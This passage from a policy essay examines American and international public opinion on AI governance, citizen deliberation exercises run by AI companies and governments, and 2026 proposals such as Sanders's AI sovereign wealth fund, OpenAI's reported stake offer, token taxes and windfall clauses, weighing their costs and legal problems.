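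The same person could easily hold both views. Verasight's question naturally suggests a company that wants to release something dangerous and a government that wants to stop it, whereas in ITIF's the government wants to do something dangerous and the company wants to stop it. Many people may want whoever is more cautious to win. If so, they want each side to be able to veto the other, rather than either side to be in charge, and the headline "Americans trust government over AI companies" would leave this out.

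RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked more directly about control in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. In spring 2025, they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The options included private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships.

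Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion. It could also mean that the respondent distrusts everyone on the list, and the survey can't distinguish the two. Either way, neither a few private companies nor a single national project was the favorite, and these are the arrangements Americans are most likely to get.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of made-up regulations and chose one from each pair. The regulations varied at random in three ways:

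- whether they aimed at safety or innovation
- whether government or technology firms were in charge
- whether they were national or international.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one changed people's choices. People sometimes had to give up one feature they liked to get another. This avoids some of the trouble with ordinary polls, in which almost everyone says yes to safety because they don't have to give up anything for it.

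Safety mattered by far the most. A regulation aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, roughly 56% against 44%. Putting the government in charge instead of the firms made a difference of only about 3 points. In the workplace, people had no clear preference between the two, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. The experiment didn't vary who owns or builds AI, or what a regulation would cost the respondent. But it suggests that many people care more about what the rules achieve than about who makes them, which is a difficulty for philosophers who think that who makes the rules matters in its own right.

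Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite, defined as highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. The elite cared less about safety and more about having the government in charge. Most people who decide AI policy come from this group, so their views may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

### Slowing down

Large majorities say they would accept slower progress in return for more safety. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. A year later, nearly 8 in 10 voters polled by Fox News (2026) put safeguards ahead of innovation. Annenberg found that 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.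 In Verasight's survey, 81% would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk.

Different pollsters got similar results here with different samples and wordings, so this finding is much sturdier than the 69% for public ownership. Support still depends on the alternative offered. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2024 question in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign enemies, which few people would oppose. Caution would probably have received less support if the question had described it as letting China get there first, although Verasight found that people were less worried about falling behind China than about any of the other five dangers on its list, including job loss and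 cyberattacks.

Democrats and Republicans also disagree about how to slow AI. Fox News found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international project would need support from both groups for decades.

Many of the people answering these questions know little about the subject. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the consultancy Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults record spoken answers in spring 2026, and most knew too little to tell the AI companies apart. A person who knows nothing about Anthropic's share classes can still be right to want some control over a technology that could take their job. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that nearly four in five Americans think they have little or no influence on how companies develop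 AI or how governments regulate it. These surveys leave open what people would say if they had time to learn about the subject.

### Asking people after they have learned something

In a deliberation, organizers gather ordinary people, ideally chosen at random, and give them information and time to discuss it before asking for their opinions. This can change people's minds a great deal. In 2019 researchers brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss national politics. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before they could apply to live and work in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

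AI companies have sponsored several exercises of this kind, and governments have run a few.

| Sponsor | Who took part | What they decided | What the sponsor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot, about half of which matched Anthropic's own | Trained a research model on them and later added one principle to Claude's rules |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams with $100,000 each, which recruited their own participants | Mainly ways of collecting people's views | Set up a team to continue the work |
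| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots may act like people and remember past chats if users know about it | Published the results as guidance for its products |
| Belgium's government, 2024 | 60 randomly chosen residents | Nine messages about AI in Europe | Presented them during its presidency of the EU Council |
| Taiwan's government, 2024 | About 450 citizens | Online platforms should verify advertisers and answer for scam ads | Passed a law with similar rules a few months later |
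| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules for its models | Changed some of the rules where people disagreed |
| Stanford and several technology companies, 2025 | About 500 people in the United States and India | AI agents suit low-risk tasks, and should ask before final steps in riskier ones | The companies received the results as advice |

Participants in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used a website called Polis, where people write short statements and vote on other people's. They never talked to each other, so the project was hardly a deliberation. Polis groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups support. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, dropped statements without enough agreement and turned the rest into a constitution.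 A small model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and showed less social bias in tests.

So the method worked technically. But Anthropic included only one principle, about respecting people with disabilities, in the constitution of Claude 3, the model it released the next year, and the participants had no way to make it include the others.

In one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about their values, and others judged which values were wiser. Afterwards, 89% felt that the process had represented them well. That is impressive for a discussion that included abortion, but people can feel well represented even when a process changes nothing. After its 2025 exercise, OpenAI did revise its published rules where it found the participants persuasive, but it was free to reject their preferences and rejected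 some of them.

Meta's forum came much closer to a real deliberation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab supplied balanced briefing materials, and participants discussed them in small groups by video and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so the organizers could see what had changed. A company that hires a university to run such a forum will get careful advice on how a chatbot should behave, but that advice gives the public no control over larger decisions. None of the company exercises asked participants whether to build more capable AI, who should own it or whether they would pay for it.

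The Belgian panel covered a broader subject, and voters could remove its sponsor, but it had only 60 members. Even a random sample of that size can be off by 13 points on a yes-or-no question, and people willing to give up three weekends to talk about AI may differ from those who aren't. Such a panel is more useful for learning people's reasons than for estimating how many Belgians agree. If 60 people who started out bored or suspicious come to agree that a tax is fair on certain conditions, those conditions are worth knowing.

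Taiwan's exercise had the most effect. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to match the population. They met online for a day to discuss scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. The government might have passed its law anyway, since voters hated the scams and platforms were easy to blame. Still, unlike OpenAI's grant winners, the participants discussed a decision that the government was about to make and had the power to enforce.

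Even in Taiwan, the 450 citizens didn't make the law. Nobody had elected them, and most people had no chance to take part, so they had no right to bind everyone else. The same is true of people who answer an opinion poll. If 90% of respondents wanted a tax for AI safety, a government would have a good reason to propose one, but the legislature would still have to pass it before the government could collect any money.

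Ireland has combined a citizens' assembly with a national vote. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended a much more liberal law than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters supported removing the ban. A government that wanted to tax people for advanced AI could likewise give an assembly the likely cost per household, the case against the plan, and a choice of who would control the AI. It could then hold a referendum on the assembly's recommendation, having promised to follow the result.

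## Proposals to give the public a share of AI companies

Politicians and AI companies proposed several plans in 2026 that an assembly or a referendum could vote on. Most would have the companies give the public shares or money. That could repay taxpayers who had no choice about funding AI, but whether it would also give them any control depends on details such as who votes the shares.

### What the companies might owe the public

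Mazzucato argues that the public should share the reward when it has shared the risk. This is the most obvious reason for a public stake, but it supports only a modest one. Public money has recently added between 2 and 8 cents to each dollar that the largest companies spend on building, and an investor who put in that much would expect about 2 to 8 percent of the shares. Counting early public research raises the figure, though probably not to half. The public also already gets part of its return through taxes and cheaper services.

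Senator Bernie Sanders gives a different reason in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argues that companies built AI from humanity's books, songs, journalism and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He calls this accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil" and points to the funds Norway and Alaska use to share their oil money.

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports a good objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, but no government owns human knowledge. Training a model on a novel also doesn't use up the novel the way burning oil uses up the oil. An engineer who learned her trade in a public library doesn't owe the state half of her firm.

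A model can compete with the writers it learned from, so they may have a real grievance. But if companies owe writers a debt, they owe it to particular people, many of whom aren't American, and the US Treasury is an odd place to send it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. (The judge had already found that training on books was fair use.)

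The best reason for a public share is that people may need the money later. If AI does most of the work, wages could shrink while profits grow, and anyone without shares would need another income. That income could also come from other sources, such as a tax on oil, and $1,000 for everybody would barely help someone who has lost a $50,000 salary. But a stake in AI companies works like insurance, because it pays most if those companies end up earning most of the income, and little if AI disappoints and people keep their jobs. The public may also find it much harder to get a share once the companies are powerful enough to refuse. This argument supports giving the public a claim on the money, but it doesn't require giving the public voting rights.

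### Half the shares

Sanders published his U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would impose an equity tax on every company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI. Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

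The tax applies to companies that run AI data centers, make chips for them, build advanced robots, or develop models trained with more than a set amount of computing. It depends on sales, so a company can owe half its shares while losing money. A robot maker with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, but it would owe half its shares if one more contract pushed it over the threshold. This gives growing companies a strong reason to keep their sales just below the threshold.

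Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the expected size of the fund. If half of these businesses is worth $7 trillion, the whole is worth $14 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. With about 340 million Americans, the sums for different stakes come out as follows:

| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
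|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,000 |
| 5% | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $100 |
| 1% | $140 billion | $7 billion | About $20 |

These figures are yearly, so the monthly payment in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is twelve times too large.

Even $1,000 a year may be too hopeful. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to pay for its distributions, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get the $350 billion it would need. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. AI companies want their cash for data centers, and some have no profits to distribute. The fund could sell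 shares to make up the difference, but it would then lose votes.

Congress would also have to approve the payments. The bill authorizes lawmakers to spend 5% of the fund on direct payments or on health care, education and housing, but leaves the choice to later laws. In Alaska, legislators decide each year how much to pay, which is partly why the state's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

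Sanders's office adds that the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses if their value falls. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the fund fell by half, so would the payments, which would hurt people who had come to rely on them.

The office also calls this a one-time tax, which is misleading. Whenever a company issued more shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund owns $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. The original owners break even only if the company turns the $10 billion into $20 billion of value.

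Many worthwhile projects would fail that test. Companies would borrow instead, since the tax doesn't apply to loans, and the debt would make them more likely to go bankrupt. The rule would also discourage spending on safety just as much as spending on capabilities, though someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome the overall drop in investment.

### Seven people with half the votes

The shares would carry votes, and a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast them. This would be much more control than the government got from its Intel shares, which it must mostly vote as Intel's board recommends.

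With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one alone. In practice, it would usually find enough support to pass proposals too. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, now have 50.1% of the votes through a special share. The bill takes half of every class of shares, so the founders together would have about 25% and the other private owners about 25%. The commission would need the votes of only a few of these owners to win.

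OpenAI would be a harder case because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special right that doesn't depend on its 26% stake. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. If the Foundation's right belongs to a special class of shares, the fund would get half of that class. Otherwise, the public could own half of OpenAI without choosing any directors.

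The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats, and the House speaker would do so for the other three. Sanders's office describes the list as bipartisan, but the two leaders would consult the other party's committee leaders on only five of the seats and wouldn't have to follow their advice. A party that held the presidency and both houses, as Republicans did in June 2026, could therefore choose all seven commissioners. No more than four may belong to one party, but a president could fill the other three seats with friendly independents. The terms aren't staggered, so one president could replace nearly the whole commission at once.

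The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a rule much like the one for the atomic energy commissioners of 1946. The courts may not uphold that protection. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of a consumer finance agency in 2020, and in 2025 it let President Trump dismiss members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. If a president could dismiss the commissioners at will, one person would control half the votes in every large American AI company while also commanding the army and appointing the regulators, a combination that worries scenario writers.

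Even without that, four of the seven commissioners could decide how to vote the public's shares. Control by seven officials doesn't seem much more democratic than control by Anthropic's seven founders.

The officials would be easier to hold to account, though. They would have to publish all their votes, at least quarterly, and couldn't own AI shares or take a job at an AI company for five years after leaving office. Congress could change their instructions by passing a law. Voters could gradually replace the politicians who chose them, while people outside Anthropic have no similar way to replace its founders.

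The bill requires the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it doesn't rank these goals, so the commissioners would have a lot of discretion. Suppose a company wants to replace its customer service staff with AI and spend the savings on safety testing. The commission would have to weigh worker welfare against public safety, and the votes of four of the seven commissioners would decide. Other shareholders couldn't sue the fund's directors for putting any of the goals ahead of profit.

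A main purpose of Sanders's bill is to let the public slow AI down, but one clause may defeat it. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. This restriction is reasonable, since an owner of half of every competitor could easily turn them into a cartel. But voting to delay risky training runs at both OpenAI and Anthropic would arguably violate it, and delaying only one company's run would give the other the lead. A law that applied to all developers would avoid this problem without requiring the public to own shares.

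### Breaking up mixed businesses in 90 days

Google makes most of its money from advertising, and Amazon began as a shop. Such companies would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, so that the public gets half of that business and no share of the rest. The US government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T took two years from the settlement.

Separating AI businesses from other businesses would also be difficult. A search engine now uses AI to write its answers, and the same data center may train a model and store family photographs. The bill would bar the AI company from owning, lending to or sharing directors with any other kind of business, and would bar companies in other businesses from owning any part of it. Read literally, these rules would force Microsoft to give up its 27% of OpenAI and Google its shares in Anthropic within the same three months.

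A hurried sale on this scale would push prices down, as would the prospect of directors who may put other goals ahead of profit. The $7 trillion estimate uses market values from before any of this, so the fund would probably be worth a good deal less.

In June, Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be introduced again.

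### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

Sam Altman first pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, well before Sanders announced his bill, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026, an OpenAI policy paper proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026).

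If companies donate shares to such a fund, the public gains without paying for them. If the government buys the shares with tax money, the fund also helps finance OpenAI, and taxpayers could lose what they put in. A fund that also owned shares in companies that use AI would spread that risk, because some of them will profit even if competition wipes out the AI developers' profits.

At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to hand over similar stakes. A week later Altman said that reports of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie (2026), but he didn't specify any in the quoted remark.

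If OpenAI were the only company to take part and were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would pay each American about $7 a year. The $100 figure requires every company covered by Sanders's bill to take part. Even with full voting rights, a 5% stake would rarely change the result of a shareholder vote.

The timing was also awkward. Tom's Hardware connects the news with the government's decision, days earlier, to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. A gift worth tens of billions of dollars to an official who can delay a company's product would look bad in any industry. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted something in return, since Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year.

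Trump liked the idea. He told reporters in June that it would make the public a partner in the companies and that this "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The same article reports that people had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Trump also said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that Trump had voluntary stakes in mind, while Sanders wants a compulsory tax.

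His advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Children generally can't use the money in a Trump Account until they turn 18, and a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI would get nothing. A fund could pay adults immediately, but DeHaven points out that the president can't create a formal one by executive order.

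When *TIME* asked Trump on October 1 about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he still said only "I might. Maybe I could do that" (reported in Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No deal appears to have followed by early December.

### What Anthropic has proposed

Dario Amodei has mostly discussed taxes. In a May 2025 interview, he suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued for progressive taxes, either on everyone or on AI companies in particular. He warned rich people that they would get a badly designed tax if they didn't support a well-designed one.

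In 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included a national sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI, as a possible response to very fast economic change. Sanders cites the list as support for his approach, but suggesting a fund for an extreme case does not amount to agreeing to give up half the company now. Anthropic is also interested in capital accounts, through which each person would own investments directly. The Financial Express reports that the company is exploring a "digital dividend" too.

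If people hold shares in accounts in their own names rather than through a national fund, a later government can't easily cut the payments. But the public gives up its voting power, because millions of small shareholders rarely act together.

None of these proposals had become law by December, and none would change who controls Anthropic. A 3% charge would take some of the company's revenue, but its founders would still elect their directors.

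### Taxes that take no shares

The simplest way for the public to share in AI profits is the corporate income tax, which already takes 21% of them. The tax is in some ways like a 21% non-voting stake in every company. If a company earns $100 billion, the government takes $21 billion, and a 5% shareholding would bring it at most another $4 billion of what is left. OpenAI's reported offer would therefore be worth about as much as raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25%, which is still below the 35% rate that applied until 2018.

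A shareholding has some advantages over a profit tax. A company can move profits on paper to a country with low taxes, but it can't do that with the government's shares. Shares can also gain value before a company makes any profit. A small yearly tax on a company's market value would capture some of that gain. At 0.5%, a tax on AI businesses worth $14 trillion would raise $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person. The tax would be awkward for a start-up with a high valuation and no cash, which might have to pay in shares.

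A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word, and companies often charge by the million tokens. A government could tax each token a fixed amount or, as Amodei suggested, take a percentage of the price. A percentage seems better because a token from a tiny model costs far less than one from a frontier model, and prices keep falling.

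Amodei's 3% tax wouldn't raise much at first. It would bring in $1.5 billion from a company with $50 billion in revenue, or about $4 for each American. Giving every American $1,000 a year would require more than $11 trillion in AI sales, over a third of the US economy. A much higher rate would push customers towards models they can download and run themselves, which are hard to tax.

A token tax would also fall on hospitals and factories that use AI as a tool, and some might choose worse methods to avoid it. The tax is easier to defend where AI use harms other people, or as a way to slow the replacement of workers while they retrain. But it would apply in the same way to a company replacing its translators and a student practicing French.

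In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the windfall clause, a contract rather than a tax. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company would give away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

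World output is roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion. A company that earned $200 billion would owe less than $1 billion. One that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or about $21 for every person on Earth. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to commit early because signing costs a company very little while such profits seem unlikely.

A promise of this kind depends on enforcement. A company with $2 trillion in profit could afford the best lawyers and might be able to ignore the courts. OpenAI's history isn't encouraging. In 2019 it capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the charity, but its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. No frontier AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause.

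### Public finance when wages shrink

These proposals also differ in how well they would work if AI replaced most human labor. Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. In an economy with a total income of 100, where 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is profit taxed at 20%, the government collects 26. If AI turns half of the wages into profit, the government collects 23, while more people need its help.

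The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood address this problem in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, which describes two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on consumption could then become the main source of revenue. A rich shareholder pays such a tax when spending money, wherever it came from, and the tax doesn't discourage anyone from investing. On its own, the tax falls heavily on poor people, who spend nearly everything they have, so a government would have to return some of the revenue to them.

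In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most economic output and also use a growing share of it, for example to build more computers. A tax on what humans consume then misses much of the economy, and the government has to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake.

Suppose the AI systems are worth 100 and grow by 20% a year. If people take 20 each year, the systems stay the same size and people get 20 forever. If people take only 5% of the systems' value each year, the rest grows by 15% a year, and the amount people take each year passes 20 after about ten years, so patient people should take less now. The right tax rate therefore depends on how much people value the present over the future. The argument about a fund's 5% payout is essentially about the same question.

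The harvest model assumes that a government can make the owners of AI systems pay, but they might lobby against the tax or move their systems abroad. The model therefore helps a government to set a rate but not to collect the tax.

### Courts, and companies that leave

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, and Sanders's bill describes its charge as a tax. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to pay raisin growers when it took part of their crop, although it might have been allowed to limit their sales to much the same effect. Newly created shares differ from an existing crop, but a demand for half the ownership of a company, with voting rights, looks more like that case than an ordinary tax on profit does. If a court ordered compensation, it might come to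 $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning property, among the states by population, except for taxes on income. The bill avoids this rule by calling its charge an excise on AI activity. If a court disagreed, the tax would be unworkable. Mississippi has just under 1% of Americans, so companies there would have to hand over about $60 billion in shares, whether or not they had that much. A higher tax on profits raises neither problem, which is a good reason to prefer it if money is the main aim.

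Companies might also try to leave the United States. Under the bill, a company that moves its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders keep more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stay in the United States. That would stop companies from moving only on paper, though the rule has an exception for those with substantial business in their new country. The rule would do less to stop researchers from starting new companies in places like London or Singapore, and investors might follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble moving because they need American chips, data centers and customers.

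People with no connection to the founders would lose money too. Someone with $10,000 of AI company shares in a retirement account would lose about half of that and need five annual payments of $1,000 to recover the loss.

### An owner that also regulates

DeHaven argues that the government can't be neutral towards a company it partly owns while it also buys from, taxes, investigates and sometimes prosecutes that company. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by The Financial Express, makes a similar point about officials who start to care more about their investment than the public interest. If a regulator's decision to block a dangerous model cut AI share prices by 10%, the fund in Sanders's plan would lose $700 billion, and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Voters as well as officials would then have a reason to want the model approved.

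The government already profits from every company through the corporate tax, so a 5% stake would add only about a fifth to its existing conflict of interest, while a 50% stake would nearly triple it. To reduce the conflict, a government could invest in the whole stock market, so that its returns depended less on a few AI companies, or give the shares to a body that has no contact with the regulator. Sanders's bill separates the commission from the regulators, though the president appoints both.

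According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren is concerned that a government with money in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong reason to save the company from failure. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's own money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one from ordinary taxes. Zuckerman suspects that the companies see a public stake partly as insurance in case they never become profitable. If so, taxpayers might still pay for AI, through a rescue that nobody had voted on in advance.

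### People in other countries

Nearly all the money in these plans would go to Americans. Sanders argues that AI is built on the knowledge of humanity and must benefit humanity, but his bill would pay only people in the United States. A Kenyan journalist whose articles helped train a model would get nothing, and neither would a call center worker in Manila who lost a job to it, though both would share the technology's risks. If the fund's $350 billion were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year, which is little to most Americans but about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

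Foreigners would have no vote on the commission either. Their exclusion is probably deliberate, since American voters are unlikely to support a tax whose proceeds mostly go abroad. A national government also has duties to its own citizens that it doesn't have to foreigners. Those duties can justify paying Americans first, but they are a weak reason for giving Americans everything that Sanders himself says the companies owe to humanity.

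Other countries can raise a little money from AI themselves. A government can't tax the shares of a company based abroad, but it can tax what its own residents pay to use a model, so even a country with no AI industry could adopt a token tax or an ordinary sales tax. The United States may object. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Of the plans described here, only the windfall clause was designed from the start to share the money with the whole world, and it depends on companies agreeing to sign it.
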